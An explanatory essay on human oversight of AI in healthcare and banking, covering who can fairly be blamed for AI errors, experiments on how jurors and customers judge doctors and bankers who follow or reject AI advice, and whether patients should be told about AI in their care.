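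A referral does less than a handover because the chatbot only shows a phone number, and the user has to call it and explain everything again. Nobody at the company has to read the conversation or check whether the user reached anyone. This may be the most realistic duty for a company with millions of users and no clinicians, and a crisis line's trained staff are likely to help more than an ordinary support agent would. A clinic can do more because it has clinicians and knows who the patient is.

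But the clinic in the earlier example may fall outside both laws, because each excludes chatbots used only for customer service, and a tool that books appointments doesn't simulate a relationship. The clinic still has a general duty of care to its patients, but neither law specifies what it should do when someone mentions self-harm while cancelling an appointment.

Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but they can't let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. This avoids mid-therapy handovers, but people lose a service that is available in the middle of the night. Those who can't get a therapist may turn to a general-purpose chatbot instead.

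Other states are still adding rules. Colorado adopted some under its Chatbot Safety Act on 19 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That number won't include people whose crisis the software missed. A clinic can check its own chatbot for such failures by sending it test messages, including indirect ones such as "I won't need any more appointments", and timing how long a clinician takes to reply. It should send some at night and at weekends, when most staff are off duty.

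## When the person overseeing an AI can fairly be blamed

Suppose a radiologist signs a report that repeats a mistake by the software, and the patient comes to harm. Under a principle much older than AI, she is to blame only if she knew, or should have known, about the danger and could have done something to prevent it. She therefore can't plead ignorance of what the software's instructions said if she received them and never opened them.

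Blame differs from liability, which is a legal duty to pay compensation. A hospital can be liable for a defective device even if nobody there behaved badly. Blame also differs from being answerable, which means having to explain what happened. A radiologist owes that explanation because she signed the report, whether or not she was at fault.

### Four conditions for an overseer

In 2026, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed four conditions for effective oversight of medical AI. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the overseer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. These conditions are meant to keep patients safe, but they can also be used to judge whether an overseer is to blame, because they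 determine what she can find out about a case and what she can do about it.

| Condition | How an overseer can lack it | What she might still be blamed for |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nobody told the radiologist that the software misses more on images from the new scanner | Overlooking a fault that any radiologist would see |
| Time | A loan officer has two minutes per file | Confirming a refusal without opening the file |
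| Authority | A junior officer needs a manager's signature to reverse a refusal | Not asking for the signature |
| Ability | The software sends all-clear letters before a doctor can stop them | Not reporting a wrong letter once she finds it |

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much of it an overseer needs depends on the error. A radiologist with one minute per scan can't fairly be blamed for missing a tiny bleed, but she might be for missing one that a trainee would spot at once. Comparing overseers with their colleagues also helps in judging blame. In the study of AI-drafted messages, most physicians missed each planted error, so missing one doesn't show that a doctor was less careful than her peers.

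Sometimes the fault lies in an earlier choice. If a radiologist has only a minute per scan because she took on extra paid work, she is responsible for the shortage of time, but if the hospital set the pace, the hospital is responsible. Blame is harder to assign when a radiologist knows the pace is unsafe and keeps signing off on scans. She should tell someone who can change the pace, and once she has, most of the responsibility passes to that person.

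The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, applies a similar principle to managers in its guidance on workplace misconduct, which isn't about AI. Mondaq's *The New FCA Non-Financial Misconduct Rules* explains that the FCA would not hold a manager responsible for misconduct he couldn't reasonably have known about or had no authority to act on. It would be strange to judge a junior loan officer who oversees an AI more strictly than a manager.

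### The moral crumple zone

Critics object that naming a human overseer shifts responsibility from the people who make and buy AI systems to the staff who use them. This objection goes back to the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the technology's reputation despite having had little control over the system.

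One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Early newspaper reports blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

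Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the designers had left them without the information they needed and that managers had ignored filters that kept clogging. Judged by the four conditions, the operators had the authority and ability to intervene but lacked knowledge, so their intervention did harm. A radiologist given only an override button would be in no better position.

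*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an article in The BMJ, applies the objection to medicine. It argues that having clinicians approve AI outputs shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already have too little time and attention for their patients. In its example, a hormone specialist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to justify not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the AI was right.

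The specialist has the authority to override the tool and can easily do so, but she may not know how often its warnings are right when an experienced doctor sees a cyst. Without that figure, she can't tell how much the warning should change her mind. The provider or the hospital could measure it, but she can't work it out from one patient.

Other critics think medicine asks too much of the individual clinician. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price notes that national bodies and hospitals can do some of the work of checking AI, but much of it falls to whoever is treating the patient. According to the Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he urges policymakers to reduce the clinician's role. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) adds that a single reviewer can miss harms to people who belong to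 several disadvantaged groups at once. A doctor who sees one such patient a month can't notice that the AI underestimates their risk, however carefully she reads each result.

These arguments and selected cases don't show how often staff take the blame for failures they couldn't have prevented. The law also gives providers and deployers their own duties, and appointing an overseer doesn't remove them. But an overseer does give an organisation someone else to blame. In the Air Canada case, where no employee was checking the chatbot's replies, the tribunal held the company liable.

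### Tools that the employer chose

One reply to these critics is that professionals have always answered for their tools. A surgeon who operates with an instrument she knows is faulty can't blame the manufacturer. This reply is good when the professional chose the tool. A family doctor who subscribes to a diagnostic app could have read its test results, tried it on old cases and cancelled it if it did badly.

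Most hospital doctors and loan officers don't choose their AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a doctor who uses AI during an endoscopy can't inspect the training data, change an update, or detect by herself a gradual change in the patients that makes them different from those in the data. The hospital can test the system, decline to buy it, or switch it off.

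Medicine already divides responsibility for tools that the employer chose. If a hospital's blood analyser gives a wrong potassium result, few people would blame the doctor who relied on it, unless the result was plainly impossible for that patient. The doctor is responsible for how she used the result, and the hospital is responsible for whether the analyser was fit for use. This tradition supports dividing responsibility for AI in the same way.

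Catching the system's errors is part of an AI overseer's job, whereas the doctor is not appointed to catch the analyser's. By accepting the job, the overseer takes on a duty to look for errors, but only those she has the means to find. She also remains responsible for using the system only for its intended purpose and for reporting faults she notices.

### The double bind

The thyroid specialist could face criticism whichever way she decides. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in psychiatry. A psychiatrist may feel exposed if she departs from an officially approved tool without recording why, and just as exposed if she follows it and the patient comes to harm.

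Not using AI could become risky too. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) propose the term "professional exigibility" for the question of when people can reasonably expect a professional to use a proven AI capability. Once that expectation is reasonable, a doctor who ignores the tool may have to justify her decision.

Doctors have always had to choose between treatments that can each go wrong, so facing two risks isn't unfair in itself. It is unfair to judge the decision by its outcome instead of by what the doctor could have known. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, illustrate this with a 75-year-old patient who has a history of bleeding and a small blood clot in the lung. A hypothetical, well-tested AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the experienced Dr Parker prefers to monitor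 the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding. The guidelines don't settle which is better.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, whether Dr Parker waits and the clot grows or follows the AI and the patient bleeds from the drug. Pozzi and colleagues consider three general rules for disagreements between a doctor and an AI: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another doctor. They find that each can be right in some cases but none works for all, partly because the doctor and the AI may both be wrong or both partly right. A fair reviewer would therefore ask whether Dr Parker considered the bleeding risk, the size of the clot and the patient's wishes.

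Madeira and colleagues recommend that institutions require psychiatrists to give reasons for following high-stakes AI outputs as well as for overriding them. Otherwise, a reviewer would have no written reasons to examine when a psychiatrist had followed the AI.

Fear of blame can also affect care before anyone sues. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively under legal and professional pressure. The survey wasn't about AI, but a psychiatrist who already admits patients to protect herself might well do so more often if a risk score is on file.

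### How people judge doctors who reject AI advice

Several experiments have tested whether a doctor is more likely to be blamed for accepting an AI's advice or for rejecting it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

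| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In 2020, American participants rated doctors who gave the same dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it, whether or not the dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Participants were therefore harder on a doctor who rejected good advice than on one who followed bad advice. They even rated a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice slightly lower than one who gave an unusual dose on its advice.

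By 2023, the benefit of having followed the AI had shrunk to 0.42 points among Americans. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the overall pattern persisted, but a doctor deciding how much to worry should also consider the smaller effect. Among German adults, following the AI made almost no difference when the doctor gave the unusual dose.

Radiologists face a similar penalty in experiments. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits over missed findings. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

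| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Some of this extra blame is fair, because a radiologist who receives an alarm has more reason to look again than one who doesn't. The strength of that reason depends on how often the alarms are right. Suppose 10 of every 100 alarms are for real bleeds, and a radiologist confirms nine of those and dismisses the other 91 alarms. She has made one mistake in 100 decisions, but a jury would hear only about the alarm she wrongly dismissed.

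Hindsight makes it harder to judge the overseer fairly. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors can see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out, and then find it hard to excuse the person who missed it. A saved image with the AI's mark on it would show jurors the abnormality in the same way.

How radiologists use AI also affects how people judge them. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if he or she had read the scan only once, after the warning. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after the warning.

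Double reading might protect the radiologist more than the patient. It probably looks more careful, and it may be, but in the trial by Everett and colleagues, forming a view first made no clear difference to accuracy. It also takes longer, as one of the researchers, Michael Bernstein, acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026). A hospital that allows one minute per scan in effect denies its radiologists this protection.

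Another of the researchers, Grayson Baird, warns that these penalties push radiologists to agree with AI even when they think it is wrong, and that patients then suffer needless tests and anxiety. That seems likely, though the experiments measured how people judge doctors, not how doctors behave. They also used short invented cases, with no opposing experts and no jury discussion. Most real malpractice cases settle, but the settlement still depends partly on what a jury would probably decide.

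### Named managers in British banks

In British banks, it is clearer who is responsible above the overseer. Under the Senior Managers Regime, introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator can penalise a manager if the bank breaks a rule in their area and the regulator shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

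The FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI on 19 October 2026 but created no new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the examples of good practice include senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, with expert help where needed. Human oversight should be more than a formality. A bank must also be able to explain who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for them, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

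Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains that firms can't outsource their responsibility to an algorithm or a vendor. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) confirms that the FCA's examples also cover tools that help staff make decisions. When a loan officer signs off on a bad refusal, the regulator can therefore ask who set the officer's workload and whether that manager knew how many mistakes were getting through.

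The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI before deciding who was responsible for it, which left staff with no clear way to raise problems. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator thinks many firms still invest too little in governance. In financial firms, the knowledge needed to oversee an AI system is typically spread across technology, operations, compliance and risk departments, according to Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation*. As a result, a manager can be formally accountable for a credit model even though the people who understand it report to someone else.

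In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle: AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, Rundle (2026) also objects that the FCA's findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. He has a point, since "reasonable steps" could mean reading a monthly report or testing reviewers with planted errors, and managers need to know in advance which would be enough. But a fixed list of steps would quickly go out of date, and managers might do only what was on it.

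### Whether medicine should copy the banks

The EU's AI Act requires the hospital, as deployer, to appoint competent overseers, but it doesn't require a named manager to answer for their working conditions. The case for adding that requirement is that managers control most of the four conditions. A manager decides how many scans a radiologist reads per hour, whether anyone tests the software locally, and what happens to a doctor who overrides it. If nobody in management answers for those choices, the overseer is the only named person accountable for the decision.

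Hospitals would have trouble copying the regime exactly. In a small practice, the doctor may also be the manager, so naming a manager would add nothing. A hospital manager without medical training might be unable to judge whether a sepsis model is safe and would have to rely on the clinicians he is answerable for. He could also be blamed unfairly himself if the board buys a system against his advice and refuses to pay for enough staff. The FCA's examples don't show that naming managers has reduced the number of AI errors that reach bank customers.

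Even so, medicine would do well to copy the core of the arrangement by giving one named manager a duty to take reasonable steps to get overseers what they need. The four conditions should apply to that manager too. It would be unfair to blame him for a shortage of radiologists if he had asked for more and the board had refused.

A hospital could also copy the banks' approach to near-misses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If radiologists report the AI errors they catch, managers can learn about a weakness before it harms anyone, and can't later say they had no warning.

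Naming a manager would not settle who compensates the patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they weren't careless. Madeira and colleagues explain that courts can sometimes presume a defect when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. But the directive doesn't cover a sound product that a hospital uses badly. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims easier, but listed it for withdrawal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients harmed by poor oversight therefore still depend on national negligence law.

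### One missed bleed and four parties

An invented case shows how to divide responsibility. A 68-year-old man comes to hospital after a fall. Software examines his brain scan and marks nothing. A radiologist with one minute per scan reports that there is no bleed. There is a small one, and by morning he has permanent brain damage. An investigation finds the following:

- The provider knew that its software missed 20% of bleeds on images from a new type of scanner, compared with 5% on the old type. It mentioned this in an update note to the hospital's IT department.
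- The hospital installed the new scanner in June. It didn't test the software on the new images or pass on the note.
- The head of imaging cut the reading time from four minutes to one in August. In September the radiologists told him in writing that this was unsafe, and he changed nothing.
- The radiologist had signed that letter. She didn't know about the scanner problem, and the bleed was visible to someone who looked for several minutes.

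Madeira and colleagues propose dividing accountability according to who had control and who could have prevented the harm. Suppose, for example, that with one minute radiologists catch 40% of the bleeds the software misses, and with four minutes they catch 80%.

| Situation | Missed by the software, per 1,000 bleeds | Still missed after review |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | 200 | 120 |
| Radiologists try harder and catch 50% in one minute | 200 | 100 |
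| Radiologists get four minutes | 200 | 40 |
| Software works as well as on the old scanner | 50 | 30 |
| Both of the last two changes | 50 | 10 |

If the radiologists had tried harder, they would have prevented 20 of the 120 missed bleeds. The manager could have prevented 80 by restoring the old reading time. The provider and the hospital could have prevented 90 by fixing the software's problem with the new scanner, or a similar number by going back to the old scanner until the provider had fixed it. But control isn't enough for blame, so how the blame is divided must also depend on what each party knew.

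| Party | What it knew or should have known | What it could have done | Fair allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | That misses were four times as common on the new scanner | Shown a warning on every affected scan, or blocked the software on that scanner | Serious blame, because a note to the IT department was unlikely to reach a radiologist |
| Hospital, as deployer | That it had changed the scanner, and what the note contained | Tested the software and told its radiologists | Serious blame, and probably a duty to compensate the patient |
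| Head of imaging | That his own radiologists considered the pace unsafe | Restored the reading time or asked the board for more staff | The most personal blame, because he had a specific warning and the power to act |
| Radiologist | That she was rushed, but not that the software had become less reliable | Spent longer on this scan while other patients waited | Little or no blame, but a duty to explain what happened and help to prevent a repeat |

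These judgments of blame don't have to add up to 100%. The head of imaging is no less at fault because the provider also hid an important warning in an update note. By contrast, a court that awards €500,000 in damages has to divide it, so every euro the provider pays reduces what the hospital owes.

Different facts would change how the blame is divided. If the provider had never disclosed the scanner problem, much of the hospital's blame for not warning its radiologists would pass to the provider, although the hospital should still have tested the software on its new images. If the head of imaging had asked the board for more radiologists and been refused, the board would bear most of his share. If the radiologist had known about the scanner problem and had four minutes for the scan, but signed the report after five seconds so that she could leave early, most of the personal blame would be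 hers.

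## What patients and bank customers are owed

The hospital owes the man with the missed bleed more than compensation. His family may want someone to explain what happened, and they might have wanted to know beforehand that software was helping to read his scan.

There are two reasons to involve a person in such decisions. The outcome reason is that the person makes the decision better, for example by finding a bleed the software missed. The dignity reason is that anyone facing a serious decision should be able to put their case to someone who can understand it, answer them and change the result. A hospital can test the outcome reason by counting errors, but the dignity reason might still apply even if involving a person led to more errors.

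### If the AI is more accurate alone

Suppose an AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer checks them all, corrects five of the mistakes and turns 15 right decisions into wrong ones, which leaves 30 mistakes. This is plausible because AI alone outscored doctors who used it in several of the trials described earlier.

If only outcomes matter, the hospital should stop the reviews. The best argument for stopping them is that the ten extra mistakes happen to real people. A woman whose cancer the AI found and the reviewer dismissed could fairly ask why the hospital kept a step that did more harm than good. Telling her that human contact has value would be a poor answer, especially if she never met the reviewer.

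The best argument on the other side is that each person has to live with their own decision, whatever the error rate across 1,000 people. The 20 who get wrong decisions can't do much about them unless somebody has a duty to listen. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley has argued that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, partly because a patient's trust places moral obligations on a clinician. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust would extend to AI. Even if Mainz is right, a person is still needed to apologise for a mistake and correct it.

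Neither reason justifies the reviewer in this example, because she makes the results worse and never speaks to the people concerned. Respecting people's dignity requires having someone available when a patient or customer objects. Suppose the hospital drops the routine reviews and 60 of the 1,000 people ask to speak to someone, including eight of the 20 with wrong decisions. If the staff member who speaks to them learns new facts, corrects six mistakes and makes two new ones, 16 mistakes remain, compared with 20 for the AI alone.

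The two reasons conflict only if these conversations also make decisions worse. Suppose the staff member corrects two mistakes but makes six new ones, leaving 24 in total. The hospital could let her listen and correct the data but leave the decision to the AI. That would protect accuracy, but a patient whose objection doesn't fit into a data field would get sympathy without any chance of changing the decision.

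Whether the four extra mistakes are acceptable depends on who they could harm. A patient who chooses a less accurate doctor for her own diagnosis takes the risk herself, much as she does when she refuses a treatment. But if a person mistakenly moves her up the queue for intensive care, another patient may die.

*Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes a study in which most participants preferred a human provider even if it meant a higher risk of misdiagnosis. But they may not have believed that the AI was better at diagnosis. In an experiment described in *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, people's trust in an AI hardly changed when they learned that it had outperformed a doctor.

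### The argument for telling patients

If patients don't know that AI shaped their care, they can't ask about it. The usual argument that clinicians must tell them has three premises:

1. A clinician must tell a patient whatever a reasonable person in her position would consider significant for her decision.
2. The fact that AI shaped her diagnosis or treatment is significant in this way.
3. Telling her does not do more harm than good.

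The first premise is a familiar legal standard for informed consent, and most of the dispute is about the other two. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects four arguments that clinicians have a duty to disclose their use of tools that support their decisions.

The argument closest to the second premise is that many patients would decide differently if they knew about the AI. Hatherley replies that doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures and their last 30 patients without telling patients so. He adds that patients' preferences can't settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might want to know whether their doctor was gay, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them.

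Hatherley also objected that there was no evidence that people avoid doctors who use AI. Experiments have since found some. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults rated advertisements for family doctors. Their willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration and 3.16 when the doctor used it for diagnosis. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* that people were also less willing to follow a treatment plan from a doctor who used AI. They compared these doctors with ones who advertised that they never used AI, which may have made the difference larger than it would be in a real clinic.

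These results address only Hatherley's point about evidence. A better reply to his point about preferences is that some patients have good reasons to care whether AI is used, such as when nobody has tested the tool on people like them or when it sends their records to an outside company. The second premise is therefore true of only some uses of AI.

Another argument for telling patients about AI is that it carries risks, such as bias and poor performance in new hospitals. Hatherley answers that a hospital should fix these problems or not use the tool, and that doctors don't disclose their own biases either. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, agree that a patient's consent can't excuse a poorly tested tool. This seems right, though testing never removes all the risk. Doctors still tell patients about the side effects of well-tested drugs, because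 a patient can decide not to take them.

A third argument is that patients have a right to refuse AI, which they can't exercise unless they know it is being used. Defenders base this right on patients' reasonable worries about society's future, such as AI taking control of key institutions. Hatherley objects that patients could then refuse almost anything, and that hospitals can't afford to run a second service without AI. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish two requests that this objection treats as the same. A patient may ask her doctor not to put her records into a language model, or she may ask the hospital to provide a scanner without AI, which is harder to justify. Hatherley's point about cost is much stronger against the second request than the first.

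The last argument is that AI can introduce values the patient doesn't share. Hatherley's examples include IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments that prolonged life over those that preserved its quality. He replies that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who knows about those values can still discuss the options. A notice that "AI assisted in your care" wouldn't help this patient. She needs to know that one treatment may help her live longer while another may give her a better quality of life, whether the recommendation came from software or a book.

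### Notices that worry people without informing them

The third premise fails if hospitals disclose everything, because a patient who receives 20 notices will probably miss the important one. In *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, Ellertson and Sharp (2025) imagine a hospital that uses AI to choose its hand sanitiser supplier, and ask whether every bottle should carry a label. In a focus group described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also get permission for each type of suture.

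Hatherley's deeper worry is that disclosure could protect hospitals instead of patients. A hospital might install a weak tool, mention it on a form and later argue that the patient knew. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by making clear that a notice doesn't weaken a patient's claim over poor care.

The best reply to these objections is practical. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* points out that a patient who knows AI contributed to her scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors. This holds even if she has no choice about the tool. A man who knows that software drafted the note of his visit has a reason to read it, and may see that it leaves out the tablets he stopped taking. The argument is much weaker for telling patients about a sepsis alert that runs in the background, because a feverish patient can't check it.

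A notice can also be honest without alarming many people. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of a patient panel at Duke University to read replies to invented messages. The members were satisfied with 78% of replies labelled as written by AI and 82% of those labelled as written by a doctor. The most popular of five notices described the message as written by the doctor "with the support of automated tools". But that wording would mislead patients if the doctor had changed only the greeting in an AI draft.

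### What patients say they want

In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% of American adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about its use of AI. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Patients want a say over AI in their care* reports that 81% wanted to know if AI analysed their scans or made a diagnosis. Responses differed by race. According to Pew Research Center, 86% of White adults and 64% of Black adults wanted to know about AI in a diagnosis.

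Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 198 patients at a German university hospital in 2022 and 2023. Of these, 161 completed a later version of the questionnaire, which asked about particular uses of AI.

| Use of AI | In favour of it | Want to be told |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 87% | 81% |
| Support during procedures | 65% | 64% |
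| Treatment decisions | 55% | 75% |
| Deciding the order of patients | 25% | 45% |
| Selecting patients | 17% | 46% |

Patients most wanted to hear about the use they most approved of, so wanting information doesn't necessarily signal distrust. Fewer wanted to hear about AI in triage, although most patients opposed it. They may have felt that a notice wouldn't address their objection. 16% wanted no information about any of these uses, which is a reason to keep notices short and let patients ask for more.

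Interviews show why patients differ on whether they want to know if their doctor uses AI. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared his doctor to a plumber whose tools he would never ask about. Another wanted to be told, so that he would know AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, interviewed 20 members of American hospitals' patient councils. The participants agreed strongly that hospitals should inform patients about AI (4.48 out of 5) but were close to neutral about a right to opt out (3.33). The researchers propose three levels (disclosure, assent and consent), depending on the clinical risk and how much say the patient needs. The participants were mostly White and highly educated, and had volunteered to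 advise a hospital, so they may be more interested in questions about AI in care than most patients.

In some places, the law requires more disclosure than Hatherley would. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains that, since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that patients be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and that Italy requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. A parliament may reasonably pass such a law because voters want it, even if, without it, a doctor who stayed silent would do nothing wrong.

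A sensible rule would have clinicians tell a patient about AI when it talks to her, substantially shapes her diagnosis or treatment, or sends her data somewhere she wouldn't expect. They should also tell her what she can do about it. For other uses of AI, a public list on the hospital's website would be enough.

### What a banker's final say changed

Telling people that a human has checked an AI's advice also affects how they respond to it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained an AI on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time.

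In the first stage, 27 bankers each judged ten loans, saw the AI's estimate of the risk, and gave their final advice on whether to invest. Their advice matched the AI's in 70% of cases, so they weren't simply copying it. They were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. The study found no sign that they improved it, and with so few bankers it can't rule out a modest loss.

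In the second stage, 130 customers visiting two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, then received advice and decided again. The researchers randomly split them into three groups and told them that the advice came from an AI, a banker working with an AI, or a banker. The last two groups received the same advice, which was the bankers' most common recommendation for each loan.

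A banker's involvement made customers more willing to follow the advice. On the four loans for which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when they thought a banker had been involved and 68% when they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the difference was 15.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. It was larger for risky loans (21 points) than for safer ones, where it could have been due to chance.

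Customers also did better financially when the banker was involved. Yang and colleagues put the increase in payoffs at about 45%, but they calculated it on a logarithmic scale, which gives heavy losses a lot of weight, so it doesn't mean the average customer ended up with 45% more euros.

An online experiment with 87 participants helps explain the effect. Everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time, but they followed it more often if a banker had worked with the AI. They didn't expect bankers to be especially accurate. Those who were unsure of their own decisions felt more comfortable relying on the banker, a feeling that Yang and colleagues call emotional trust.

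### Trust that a person earns or lends

A person earns trust for a system by making its advice more reliable or by taking on a duty that the customer can hold her to. The bankers in this experiment mostly did neither, and people followed the advice more because of the bankers' names, even though the bankers had not improved it.

The trust that a staff member's name adds to advice helps people when the advice is good. Suppose a banker's name leads customers to follow the advice in 15 more decisions out of every 100, whether or not it is right. If the advice is right 70% of the time, about ten or eleven of those decisions become right and four or five become wrong, a net gain of six. If the economy changes and the advice is right only 40% of the time, the name causes a net loss of three. Yang and colleagues warn about this kind of misplaced trust.

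The effect may not be the same everywhere. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found that participants had no general preference for a human adviser over an automated one. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. They rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to a doctor working with AI than to a doctor alone. So even if the advice stays the same, adding an AI to a doctor can reduce trust, although adding a banker to an AI can increase it.

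Patients can trust a system because they trust an institution to check it. In *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, one participant was happy for a family doctor to use an NHS system because the NHS would check it regularly. That trust is deserved only if the NHS does check the system. A bank that writes "your adviser has reviewed this" should know how often its advisers change the advice and whether the changes improve it. If it doesn't know, it could instead write "your adviser can answer questions about this", as long as that is true.

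### Empathy, worry and debt

AI can help with empathy, which people often cite as a reason to keep humans involved. In the Duke survey, replies drafted by AI scored 0.43 points higher than those written by doctors on a five-point scale of how cared for people felt. People were satisfied with 85% of the AI's replies and 76% of the doctors'. The AI's replies were longer and more detailed, and doctors had checked them for accuracy.

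Feeling cared for is a benefit, but it falls under the outcome reason. A warm message doesn't show that anyone has understood the patient's problem or will act on it. A clinic could use AI for the wording and still have a nurse phone a patient who writes that she can't cope. Similarly, if an AI scribe saves a doctor three minutes per visit, the patient gains only if the doctor spends some of that time listening to her.

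False alarms can harm people even when no unnecessary treatment follows. If software sent all 107 alarms from the earlier example of a rare condition straight to patients' phones, 99 people might spend the night worrying about a condition they don't have. Unless the condition is urgent, a clinician should check the alarm first, then tell the patient that about one in 13 people with this result has the condition and say when to expect more information.

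Silence from a clinic can also frighten patients, and they may not wait for a reply. In a survey by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 51% of American adults had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. A clinic's own AI could well serve a patient better at midnight than a general chatbot, because it has access to her record and can call a nurse.

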